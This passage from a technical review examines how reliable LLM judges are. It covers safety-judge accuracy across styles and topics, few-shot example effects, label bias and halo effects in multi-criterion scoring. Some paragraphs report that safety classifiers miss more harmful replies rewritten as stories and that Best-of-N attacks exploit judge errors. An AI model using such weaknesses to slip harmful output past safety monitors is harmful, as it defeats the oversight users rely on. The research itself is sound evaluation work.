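Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested whether judges keep working as the models they evaluate improve. They trained judges on maths and general knowledge answers from either older, weaker models or newer, stronger ones. On the maths problems, the weak models were right 17% to 26% of the time and the strong ones 42% to 50%. The judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair containing one correct and one incorrect answer, both from the same model, so recognising which model was better could not help it.

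On the maths data, every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, for all three base models and all three training methods. The mismatch between training and test answers must account for some of the loss, because judges trained on strong models' answers did worse on weak models' answers. Strong models' wrong answers may also be more convincing, but if that were the only cause, both groups of judges should have done worse on strong models' answers.

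The loss occurred mainly when judges trained on weak models' answers rated strong ones. Judges trained on strong models' answers did about as well on weak ones as judges trained on weak ones, and sometimes better. All the judges also lost some accuracy on questions they had not seen in training.

These judges are fine-tuned, so the results don't transfer directly to the gym's prompt. A developer who rewords a prompt until it works on one chatbot's replies is also fitting the prompt to that chatbot, but by trial and error and with far fewer examples.

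### Safety judges on new styles and topics

Differences between chatbots usually involve style and content at once. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, changed only the style. They took 100 model replies, half of them harmful, and had another model rewrite each one as bullet points, as news and as a story. People who labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels gave almost exactly the same verdicts. The table shows the share of harmful replies that four open safety judges missed:

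| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

There are only 50 harmful replies, so a change of 0.02 is one reply. The HarmBench judge's rise from 0.12 to 0.36 is 12 replies, which is hard to attribute to chance when the content is the same. Three of these judges would rate a chatbot that often answers in a storytelling style as safer than it is.

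*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested safety judges on a much larger scale, using more than 6,000 human labels on replies obtained by attacking four open models. The judges' accuracy was often close to chance, and it depended on which model had written the reply, on the attack and on the type of harm. Accuracy on all replies would be a good deal higher, because the researchers saved effort by labelling only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

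An attack's reported success rate depends on which replies the judge flags as harmful. One attack, Best-of-N, generates many replies and keeps the one most likely to count as harmful, so it also collects the judge's false alarms. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The judge's scores didn't even rank the attacks correctly there, because its errors favoured Best-of-N.

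Changing the type of harm can matter as much as changing the model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also measured how well their six judges agreed on whether the same English replies were safe, using Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic like kappa that allows more than two raters. On requests involving violence and other obvious harms, alpha was 0.60. On requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, it was −0.04, no better than chance, although the judges still gave matching verdicts 74% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most replies in the second group unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges accepted many more.

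Without human labels, the study can't show which judges were right. But at least some must have been wrong, and a team that had validated its judge on violent requests would have had no warning of the disagreement. All the replies came from GPT-4o-mini, so the difference here came from the topic, not the system.

The wording of a prompt also matters more on some sources than on others. In Zhang's experiment, GPT-4.1's rate of harmful replies varied by only 2.1 percentage points across the 12 prompts, compared with 24.2 for DeepSeek V3. A developer who tried the prompts only on GPT-4.1 would have concluded that the wording hardly mattered. By topic, the largest variation was 39.6 points for copyright, where people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase is harmful. The variation was zero for harassment because the judge found no harmful replies there under any prompt.

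### Where judges held up

LLaMA Guard 3 is a partial exception. Its accuracy stayed between 0.90 and 0.93 in every style that Eiras and colleagues tried, though its false alarm rate rose from 0.12 to 0.18 on stories.

The best results come from judges that are given the correct answer. Hua and colleagues used such a judge, and its verdicts largely matched those of human annotators. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models mark Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 very hard questions, also with the correct answers supplied. Averaged over 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, the judges were 96.5% accurate. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers counted the judges' own verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the combinations agreed. Still, all 60 combinations agreed on 429 of the questions.

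The same study had the judges rate sentences without a reference answer. For sentiment, their agreement with people was 0.96 (Krippendorff's alpha) whether the prompt was short or long. For toxicity, it was 0.91 with the short prompt and 0.94 with the longest one. People had agreed with each other more about sentiment (0.86) than about toxicity (0.68). The researchers had asked Grok 4.1 to write sentences with widely varying sentiment and toxicity, which makes high agreement easier to reach. Only one model wrote the texts for each task, so the study shows that agreement can stay high when the prompt changes but provides little evidence about whether it stays high when the texts come from a different model.

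In the successful cases, the prompt usually contained what the judge needed, either a reference answer or something plainly visible in the text. For example, the six judges that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested agreed very well on whether a reply had refused a violent request (an alpha of 0.90). People also tend to agree with each other on such criteria, so the labels are less likely to change meaning between sources. The gym's relevance criterion is somewhere in the middle, because it is easy to see whether a reply explains how to cancel, but whether it "deals with part of" a vague complaint is a matter of opinion.

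Judges of similar accuracy can make different mistakes, even when the prompt includes the right answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured the share of a judge's errors that came from accepting wrong answers, and found that switching the judge model changed this share by up to 56 percentage points. This hardly affects a system's average score when only 3.5% of verdicts are wrong, but it matters more to a team that uses the judge to keep wrong answers out of its training data.

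## What few-shot examples change

When a rating prompt does badly on new conversations, developers often add a few scored examples. The gym's developers might add three old replies, one for each point on the relevance scale. In the 2023 ablation, two fixed examples brought ChatGPT's scores closer to human scores, although its replies were readable without them. The cause of the gain is unclear from the ablation because a scored example gives a judge several kinds of information at once.

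### What an example can do

| Effect | In the gym's prompt | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the output format | A lone digit follows each example conversation | Shuffle the scores among the examples; any gain in readable replies that remains comes from the format |
| Anchors the scale | The examples show how bad a reply has to be to get a 1 | On a longer scale, raise every example's score by one point and see whether the judge's average rises too |
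| Conveys the criterion | A reply that restates the request but doesn't explain how to cancel gets a 1 | Compare correct scores with shuffled ones, using the same replies and the same number of 1s, 2s and 3s |
| Biases the judge | Three examples scored 3 make another 3 more likely | Keep the rated replies fixed and change only the labels, order or topics of the examples |

Shuffling the scores is the most useful of these experiments. Suppose that without examples the gym's parser can read 80% of the judge's replies, and the readable scores correlate with people's at 0.30. Shuffled examples raise readability to 99% but leave the correlation at 0.30, while correct examples give 99% and 0.45. The format then accounts for the better readability, and the match between replies and scores accounts for the better correlation. If shuffled examples had also reached 0.45, the judge would not have been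 learning the criterion from them. (A single shuffle might happen to be unusually misleading, so the developers should average over several.)

Because correlation ignores a constant shift, a test of anchoring also has to compare the judge's average score with people's.

The dialogue studies described below did not shuffle the scores, so they show whether examples helped, but mostly not which of these effects was responsible.

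### Bias toward the labels shown

Researchers working on text classification found such biases before language-model judges were common. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) reviews the main results. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues showed that GPT-3 favoured whichever label most of its examples had. In 2022, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues found that reordering the same examples could change accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Also in 2022, Min and colleagues found that the mix of labels affected a model's output more than whether the labels were correct, which is a reason to doubt that examples will teach a judge a criterion.

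Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the mix of labels also affects a judge. Llama 3.1 8B had to decide whether a model's answer to a question about a video matched the reference answer. The prompt had four examples, each marked "Yes" (accept) or "No" (reject). The researchers kept the 200 answers from each of two benchmarks fixed and changed only the examples:

| "Yes" examples out of four | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
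|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 (two different sets) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| 3 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Three "Yes" examples raised the acceptance rate to 20 to 30 points above the human rate, but three "No" examples did not lower it. Developers tend to pick good replies as examples, which could make every system look better than it is.

Balancing the labels corrected the average but not the individual verdicts. On NExT-QA, one balanced set led to 40 false acceptances and 42 false rejections, which almost cancelled out in the average. The total of 82 errors in 200 was higher than the 73 errors with three "Yes" examples.

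To explain why the effect went only one way, Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge was already lenient, so "Yes" examples strengthened an existing tendency while "No" examples had to overcome it. Their own figures give this little support, since with balanced examples the judge was slightly stricter than people in three of the four cases. Another possibility is that both kinds of example push equally hard. Let $m_i$ be the judge's preference for "Yes" over "No" on answer $i$, and let the examples add a bias $b$, so that the judge accepts when

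$$m_i + b > 0$$

A positive bias flips answers the judge narrowly rejected, and a negative bias flips answers it narrowly accepted. If there were many narrow rejections and few narrow acceptances, only the positive bias would show. The researchers did not record the judge's preferences, so they can't tell these explanations apart. The result also depends on a single set of examples with three "Yes" labels, and that set had a different mix of question types from the others.

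### How many examples, and which ones

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Very Large Language Models on Dialog Evaluation* (early 2023), Huynh, Jiao and colleagues varied both the number of examples and how they chose them. Their main judge was TNLGv2, a 530-billion-parameter model trained only to continue text. They asked it whether a reply was good and computed the score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so there were no unreadable answers and the examples could not have helped by showing the answer format.

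The researchers compared random examples with examples retrieved by BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. The search could match either the conversation so far or the reply to be rated. These are Spearman correlations with human ratings, averaged over eight datasets:

| Number of examples | Random | Similar conversation | Similar reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.335 | 0.336 | 0.315 |
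| 8 | 0.351 | 0.404 | 0.360 |
| 12 | 0.360 | 0.433 | 0.368 |

Retrieving examples by matching the conversation made no real difference with four examples, but with twelve it was clearly better on average than picking them at random, though random examples did better on three of the eight datasets. On one set of DailyDialog conversations, the correlation was 0.688 with retrieved examples and 0.453 with random ones. If the pool contains other rated replies to the same conversation, retrieval will tend to find them, which may explain part of the gain. Adding more examples didn't always help. On a set of emotional conversations, going from four random examples to twelve lowered the correlation from 0.248 to 0.160.

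On FED, the set of older chatbot conversations, Huynh and colleagues also picked three examples by hand to cover a wide range of ratings. For the overall quality of a whole dialogue, TNLGv2 reached 0.688 with these, 0.570 with random examples and 0.531 with retrieved ones. Retrieved examples did worse than hand-picked ones on all eleven dialogue qualities and worse than random ones on ten. Similar dialogues may well have similar ratings, in which case the retrieved examples cover only part of the scale. For the overall quality of single replies, though, retrieved examples did best (0.514, against 0.475 for hand-picked ones), so a wide range of ratings doesn't always help more than similarity.

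Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, was the only model tested both with and without examples. Four retrieved examples raised its average correlation from 0.470 to 0.513, with gains on seven of the eight datasets. Even without examples, it did better on average than TNLGv2 with twelve.

### Examples combined with instructions

Later that year, Svikhnushina and Pu (2023), in *Approximating Online Human Evaluation of Social Chatbots with Prompting*, tested examples and instructions separately and together. Their judge was text-davinci-003, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, and it rated four chatbots meant to respond with empathy. There were three examples, one for each possible rating (bad, okay and good). The instructions explained how qualities such as politeness and empathy should affect the overall rating. These are Pearson correlations between the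 judge's average score for each system and people's:

| | No instructions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.748 | 0.651 |
| Three examples | 0.892 | 0.954 |

Plots of the scores suggest that the examples mainly anchored the scale. Without them, the judge gave scores that were too high, and adding them removed most of that bias. The instructions seem to have reduced the scatter, but they helped only when the prompt also had examples.

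The researchers counted each of the four chatbots as two systems, one for happy situations and one for unhappy ones, so the table is based on only eight points. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, because with so few points the 95% interval around 0.748 runs from about 0.09 to 0.95.

Svikhnushina and Pu then applied the method to two other collections of conversations and report that it generalises. They wrote new instructions and chose five new examples for these collections, but didn't test a version without examples. This shows that a developer can successfully rebuild the prompt for new data, but not that examples help an existing prompt carry over. On one of the collections, DSTC9, the correlation was 0.980 across 11 chatbots but 0.274 across single dialogues.

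### When four examples are worse than none

Jia, Komma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*, compared three ways of choosing examples: at random, by BM25 and by the similarity of embeddings from BERT, an older language model. The judge was Falcon-7B-instruct, a small open model. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings, and each range covers the three selection methods:

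| Dataset | No examples | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPE | 0.21 | 0.18 to 0.44 | −0.07 to 0.23 |
| MultiWOZ | −0.05 | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| ReDial | 0.09 | 0.18 to 0.24 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| SGD | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.33 | −0.12 to 0.06 |

The test sets are small, about 50 to 100 dialogues each, so chance could explain most of the differences, but the drop on SGD with four examples is too large for that. Jia and colleagues point out that SGD dialogues average 26.7 turns, so four of them make a very long prompt for a model of this size.

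The correlations give little support to the researchers' conclusion that choosing examples by similarity works better than choosing them at random. With one example, the average correlations over the four datasets were 0.27 for BM25, 0.23 for random selection and 0.22 for BERT.

Adding one example also made the judge more lenient, which Jia and colleagues do not discuss. It caught a smaller share of unsatisfactory dialogues in all 12 combinations of dataset and selection method. On SGD, the share fell from 63% with no examples to 8% with one random example. A single example can show only one rating, so this may be the same label bias that Ahmad and colleagues found, but we can't be sure without the examples' labels. A developer who looked only at the correlations for the first three datasets would have thought one example helped.

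### Examples that make a judge steadier

Examples can reduce inconsistency without making a judge agree better with people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the paper that introduced MT-Bench, tested this on pairwise comparisons. A judge was consistent on a pair if it preferred the same answer after the two answers changed places:

| Judge | Consistent, no examples | Consistent, with examples | Favours first answer | Favours second answer |
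|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 63.7% | 75.0% → 21.2% | 0.0% → 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 55.0% | 50.0% → 16.2% | 1.2% → 28.7% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 77.5% | 30.0% → 10.0% | 5.0% → 12.5% |

With few-shot examples, GPT-3.5 switched from favouring the first answer to favouring the second. Its total consistency rose by less than nine percentage points, which doesn't reflect how much the direction of its bias changed. All the percentages are multiples of one eightieth, so the test probably used only 80 pairs, and GPT-3.5's improvement would be seven of them. Claude-v1's improvement is much too large to be due to chance.

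Few-shot examples made GPT-4's verdicts more consistent, but its agreement with people was about the same with and without them.

Models with longer context windows can take hundreds of examples. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, had GPT-4o rate Llama 3 70B's answers to school maths problems from 1 to 10, with up to 512 examples in the prompt. Without examples, nearly half of the ratings changed between two runs. Consistency rose as the researchers added examples, then levelled off at around 256.

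They also tried adding questions and answers without ratings, which made almost no difference to consistency. This suggests that the judge became more consistent because of the ratings and the reasons given for them, not because it saw more maths answers.

However, GPT-4o had written those ratings and reasons itself, in earlier runs without examples. The examples could bring the judge closer to its own usual score, but they contained no information about how people would rate the answers. And if most of the examples had the same high rating, the judge could have become more consistent by repeating that rating.

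Song and colleagues asked whether the more consistent ratings were also better. They had GPT-4o compare the explanations it wrote with and without examples, and it preferred the ones written with many examples. They used no human raters and did not compare the ratings with the problems' known answers, though they could have. They argue that a judge only needs to give highly consistent results, but Tiwari's small judges were highly consistent and still disagreed with people.

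### How much depends on the judge

Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (October 2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*. Four open models rated translations, summaries, answers to questions and maths solutions in 27 languages under nine prompting strategies, producing 1.07 million scores from 1 to 5.

One strategy, "few-shot anchored", adds only two examples to the rating prompt. For translation, one example is a perfect translation that scores 5 on every criterion. The other is completely wrong and scores 1 overall, 1 for adequacy and terminology, and 3 for fluency. This low example also shows the judge that a translation can be moderately fluent and still be useless.

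The researchers then worked out how much of the variation in scores each part of the setup explained:

| Part of the setup | Share of variation in scores |
|---|---|
| Which judge | 8.7% |
| Which prompting strategy | 1.2% |
| Particular combination of judge and strategy | 5.6% |

A prompting strategy can raise one judge's scores and lower another's, leaving the average almost unchanged, so the combination of judge and strategy matters more than the strategy alone. The clearest case was translating the instructions into the language of the rated text, which raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. A prompt that works well with one judge may therefore have no effect on another judge's ratings or make them worse.

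Some of this interaction comes from Gemma 3, which rated reference answers at an average of only 2.29 out of 5 when the prompt had no examples or other additions, far below the other judges. Adding two anchoring examples brought its scores into the normal range, but so did every other strategy, including those without examples, such as telling the model that it was an expert evaluator. In this case the examples may have helped only because they made the prompt more explicit.

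About two-thirds of the rated texts were human-written references. Reference answers and translations mostly scored above 4.5, so strategies had little room to raise the scores. A high score for a good reference also doesn't show that a judge would notice a bad reply. The percentages in the table describe what moves the scores, and a strategy could move them a lot without making them more accurate.

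Mehrabi and colleagues had human ratings of model-written translations and summaries for a smaller part of the data. Giving the judge an expert role produced the highest average correlation with these ratings (0.483), so a prompt without examples did better than the anchored examples. The examples also only slightly reduced the variation in scores between languages, which was 0.133 relative to the average score with examples and 0.135 without.

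*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) more directly separates the effect of examples on how judges use the scale from their effect on agreement with people. The judges rated answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Without examples, the scores of three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters varied 0.32 times as much as people's. With examples, they varied 0.62 times as much, but their correlation with people's scores rose only from 0.081 to 0.122. The researchers reported the best version of each model at each stage, which probably makes the examples look slightly more effective than they are.

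If the judges' scores and people's scores are treated as directions in space, an angle of 90 degrees between them means no linear relation. The angle was 87.7 degrees without examples and 88.3 with them, a difference far smaller than the measurement uncertainty. The examples led the judges to use more of the scale, but their scores still had very little linear relation to people's.

Another result suggests that examples can do more than rescale a judge's scores. When the researchers fine-tuned one of the models and then put human-rated examples in its prompt, the correlation was 0.184. Using human ratings to rescale a trained judge's scores afterwards gave a lower correlation. They tried combining fine-tuning with examples on only one model, and 0.184 is still a weak correlation.

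### Examples from the conversation being judged

Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) came closest to testing the gym's situation in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*. They studied a training exercise in which the user negotiates a software contract with a simulated supplier. Each of 23 turns had two versions of the supplier's reply, one written by a person and one by a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. People rated both versions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated them with and without examples. The judge and the conversation stayed the same while the source of the replies changed, as happens when a company replaces its chatbot.

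These are Pearson correlations with people's ratings of overall quality:

| Examples in the prompt | All replies | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.519 | 0.632 | −0.001 |
| First three turns | 0.555 | 0.538 | 0.144 |
| Three random turns | 0.549 | 0.562 | 0.281 |
| First six turns | 0.629 | 0.466 | 0.358 |
| Six random turns | 0.659 | 0.516 | 0.659 |

Without examples, the judge's correlation was 0.632 on human-written replies and zero on model-written ones. Adding six random examples raised the correlation on model-written replies to 0.659 but lowered it on human-written replies to 0.516. The correlation on all replies combined also rose, coincidentally to 0.659.

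With only 23 replies of each kind, the fall on human-written replies could easily be chance, and the Spearman correlation there hardly changed (0.555 without examples and 0.562 with six). The rise on model-written replies is harder to dismiss as chance, but the 95% interval around 0.659 runs from about 0.34 to 0.84, and this was the best of four ways of choosing examples.

The results for the other criteria were weaker. With six random examples, the correlations on model-written replies were only 0.06 for naturalness, 0.12 for fitting the context, 0.28 for interest and 0.14 for using the background information. On human-written replies, the correlation for using background information fell from 0.840 to 0.079. If the examples had taught the judge what people like about a reply, at least some of these correlations would probably have improved along with the one for overall quality.

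The examples came from the same dialogue as the replies under test, so they may have given the judge information that would not apply to another dialogue. People's ratings of the model's replies fell as the negotiation went on. Examples from across the whole dialogue could have shown the judge this trend, while the first six turns could not, which would fit the gap between 0.659 and 0.358. Lu and colleagues then used the six-example judge in three other training scenarios, but nobody rated those replies by hand. The study therefore shows that examples can help a judge with a new source when they come from the conversation it is judging, but leaves open whether examples from one conversation help with another.

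### Choosing examples for a new chatbot

For the gym, the choice of judge comes first. When Huynh and colleagues gave each model four examples, the instruction-tuned Flan-T5 had correlations between 0.379 and 0.714 across the eight datasets, while OPT-6.7B, which was not instruction-tuned, ranged from 0.044 to 0.657. Current judges should be closer to Flan-T5 in this respect, but the four instruction-tuned judges that Mehrabi and colleagues tested still reacted differently to the same prompts. The developers therefore can't assume that a gain on one judge will carry over to another.

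Results with a single example can vary widely depending on which one is chosen. When Ahmad and colleagues drew five different examples, the share of NExT-QA answers that the judge accepted ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%. Some of this variation may come from the model that wrote the answers, which saw the same example. With four examples, the range was 53.6% to 57.9%, excluding the set with three "Yes" labels. The evidence for adding more than a handful is mixed, and each one adds many tokens to the prompt when conversations are long. One example per point on the scale seems a sensible start for the gym, since it covers every score and keeps the labels balanced.

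In the 2026 study of rubric modifications, few-shot examples helped with rating essays, but their benefit was less clear for instruction following. Examples may help more with qualities that are hard to define but easy to recognise than with rules that the prompt can state.

Developers can also pick examples from the judge's mistakes. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes ALLURE, a method that repeatedly adds cases where the judge's scores were furthest off. For the gym, these would include replies in which the new chatbot restates the request and then talks about membership plans. One such reply with a score of 1 would show the judge that a restatement doesn't count as an answer. The developers could not have taken that example from the old chatbot's conversations, because the old chatbot never restated anything.

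## What rating one criterion at a time changes

Suppose the gym's developers decide that relevance isn't enough, and they also want to know whether replies are polite, accurate and clear. They can ask the judge in three ways:

| Rating prompt | Scores per reply | Calls per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 1 | 1 |
| Joint template | 4 | 1 |
| Single-criterion templates | 4 | 4 |

A joint template divides the broad quality behind an overall score into criteria, which the model rates in one call. Single-criterion templates keep the same criteria but put each in its own call. Advice to rate one criterion at a time often combines these two changes, but the evidence for separate calls is better than the evidence for dividing the quality into criteria. A team that compares one overall score with four separate calls is testing both changes at once.

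### How scores in one reply influence each other

A judge generates a joint reply from left to right. By the time it scores politeness, its relevance score is already part of the text it is continuing. For a conversation $x$ and two criteria scored in order, the probability of a pair of scores is

$$P(s_1, s_2 \mid x) = P(s_1 \mid x)\, P(s_2 \mid x, s_1)$$

In separate calls, the second score does not depend on $s_1$. Suppose the gym's judge, asked only about politeness, would give a certain reply a 3 with probability 0.6. If the judge scores both criteria in one call, that probability might be 0.8 after a 3 for relevance and 0.4 after a 1, even though the reply's politeness is the same. A relevance score that is low by chance then tends to lower the politeness score too.

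This is one way to get a halo effect, which Thorndike described in human raters in 1920. The table shows four imaginary replies from the gym's chatbot, scored from 1 to 3:

| Reply | People: relevance | People: politeness | Judge: relevance | Judge: politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to cancel, warmly | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Explains how to cancel, rudely | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Describes membership plans, warmly | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
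| Describes membership plans, rudely | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Relevance and politeness have a correlation of 0 in people's scores but 0.71 in the judge's, because the judge's politeness scores have moved towards its relevance scores. The judge now gives the rude but useful reply and the warm but useless one the same politeness score. Its politeness scores still correlate with people's at 0.71, so an ordinary validity check might not reveal the problem.

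Stureborg and colleagues reported in 2024 that when a judge scored several criteria in one response, earlier scores pulled later ones towards them. Scoring each criterion in a separate call removes this influence, but the judge still reads the whole answer each time, and a warm tone can make a useless answer look more relevant. Hu and colleagues reported the same year that judges mixed up criteria even when the prompt asked about only one.

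### Judges that miss trade-offs

The halo effect distorts ratings most when one text is better than another on one criterion but worse on a second. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around such cases. Each item has a question about an image and two answers, and people said which answer was better on each of several criteria. On 315 of the 425 items, people judged each answer better on at least one criterion.

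One question about a photo asked for a man's age, as a single ten-year bracket, and a description of his hair. The first answer gave "30s" but also mentioned period clothing that the photo didn't show. The second gave "late 30s to early 40s", which isn't a single bracket, but included no invented details. People preferred the first answer for completeness and the second for factual accuracy. When OpenAI's o4-mini rated each criterion in a separate prompt, it agreed with people on both. When it rated both in a joint prompt, it chose the first answer on both, counting the age range against the second answer under accuracy as well as completeness.

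The researchers ran four judges both ways. "Conflicts resolved" is the share of conflicting pairs of criteria on which the judge agreed with people about both. Each cell gives the result with separate prompts, then with a joint one:

| Judge | Conflicts resolved, open-ended questions | Conflicts resolved, reasoning questions | Average accuracy per criterion, open-ended | Average accuracy per criterion, reasoning |
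|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.9% → 26.4% | 55.2% → 34.5% | 69.6% → 64.9% | 69.8% → 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 43.1% → 40.1% | 65.8% → 55.9% | 69.7% → 68.8% | 80.9% → 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.9% → 41.1% | 52.3% → 40.2% | 63.7% → 67.1% | 73.1% → 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | 38.5% → 43.5% | 56.6% → 61.6% | 68.5% → 70.4% | 77.4% → 79.6% |

GPT-4o resolved 26.4% of the conflicts, about the same as the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each criterion, even though the joint prompt told it to judge each criterion independently.

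GPT-5, however, did slightly better with the joint prompt on nearly every measure. Its gains could be chance (on reasoning questions they amount to about nine verdicts out of 425), but the joint prompt clearly did not hurt it as it hurt GPT-4o. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did worse with the joint prompt on reasoning questions, so a developer can't assume either that a joint template will harm a newer judge or that it won't.

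The result also depends on the measure. With the joint prompt, o4-mini got every criterion right on 36.8% of open-ended items, up from 32.8%, even though it resolved fewer conflicts. On 93 of the 299 items, all the criteria favoured the same answer, so a judge can get every criterion right by repeating one verdict.

### The order of the criteria

If earlier scores influence later ones, moving a criterion within the list should change its score. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested this with six open models. The models scored 96 stories on six criteria and 400 news summaries on four. The researchers rotated the criteria so each appeared equally often in every position.

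A criterion's average score depended significantly on its position for 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion; about three would be expected by chance. On a five-point scale, the gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and the texts. The largest gap was 0.80, for Qwen3.5-9B on summaries.

Averaging scores over different orders of the criteria significantly improved their correlation with human ratings in 6 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. The biggest gain was for GPT-OSS-20B on stories, from 0.201 to 0.290. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. But the method took 12 calls per story, each rating all six criteria, whereas rating each criterion separately would take six calls, with no criterion order to choose.

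If a prompt describes each point on the scale, the order of those descriptions affects the rating, even when each criterion is rated in a separate call. Xu and colleagues also rotated the descriptions, so a judge without position bias should have picked each position 20% of the time. On the summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last description 31.4% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 27.8% of the time.

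### Whether judges show more halo than people

Human raters, the usual standard for judges, also show the halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared human raters with LLM judges in a pre-registered audit of 12 judges that scored school essays, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data.

The comparison needs a measure that excludes genuine correlation between criteria. The audit used a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's estimated quality, the rater's severity and the criterion's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. If a rater's residuals for grammar and argument rise and fall together across essays, something other than estimated essay quality is linking them. The audit's halo score is the average correlation between residuals on different criteria.

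In the planned comparison, the judges had an average halo score of 0.264 on Brazilian exam essays, while trained human raters averaged 0.148 on two sets of American essays. The difference just exceeded the 0.10 threshold that Sunkavalli had set in advance. This suggested that the judges were worse than people, but the two groups had rated different essays, in different languages, on different criteria.

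Sunkavalli then had the judges score the American essays on the same criteria as the human raters and fitted one model to all the scores:

| Essay set | Judges, median | Judges, range | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36, 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53, 0.59 |

When the judges rated one criterion at a time, the human raters mostly showed more halo than the judges did. The human ratings had not changed, but when the statistical model included only human scores, the human raters' halo scores had been at most 0.07 on set 7 and about 0.26 on set 8.

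A likely reason is that the model estimates each essay's quality from its scores. If only two people provide scores, an impression they share counts as quality and disappears from the residuals. Once eleven judges are added, the estimate mostly reflects the judges' shared view, and people's departures from it show up as halo. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved and notes that the second comparison might never have happened if the first had favoured the judges.

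Another experiment in the audit compared each judge only with itself, so it doesn't need a human baseline. Six cheaper judges rated 125 Brazilian essays on five criteria, once with all the scores in one reply and once with a separate call for each criterion. Separate calls lowered the median halo score from 0.31 to 0.16, and the score fell for five of the six judges. Sunkavalli added this exploratory test later, but it is fairly direct evidence that much of the halo in joint replies comes from asking for the scores together. It doesn't establish that the separate scores were more accurate.

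### Agreement with people in separate and joint calls

In the 2023 ablation, joint templates did somewhat worse than single-criterion ones. Huynh and colleagues tested this much more fully in their 2026 study of rubric modifications, using two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on two tasks.

One task was following instructions. Five models had each answered 50 instructions, and three experts had given every answer an overall score from 1 to 5. The experts had also answered a series of yes-or-no questions written for each instruction, such as "Does every chapter in the generated list include a description?" The judges answered these questions either all in one call or in separate calls. In a further condition they answered separately with three examples in the prompt, one of high quality, one medium and one low. The figures are Kendall's tau between judges and people on the same kind of rating:

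| Judge | Overall score | Overall score, three examples | Questions in one call | Questions in separate calls | Separate calls, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.536 | 0.585 | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.470 | 0.578 | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Asking each question in a separate call greatly improved both judges' results, from about 0.17 to about 0.45. When the judges answered all the questions together, their probabilities leaned heavily towards "yes". In separate calls, the mix of answers looked more like the experts'. Adding three examples to the separate calls made little difference. Examples seemed to help the overall scores more, but those gains were not statistically significant.

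It is tempting to conclude from the table that one overall score beats separate questions. But the overall scores are compared with people's overall scores, and the answers to the questions with people's yes-or-no answers. Kendall's tau can't reach 1 when one side has only two labels and the other has finely graded scores. If a share $p$ of the human answers are "yes" and the judge's scores contain no ties, a perfect judge gets

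$$\tau_{\max} = \sqrt{2p(1-p)}$$

With 80% "yes" answers the maximum is 0.57, so 0.464 would be a good result.

The other task was grading school essays written for three different assignments, with four or five criteria per assignment and 13 in all. The advantage of separate calls was less consistent here:

| Judge | Separate calls significantly better | Joint call significantly better | No significant difference |
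|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 criteria | 4 criteria | 3 criteria |
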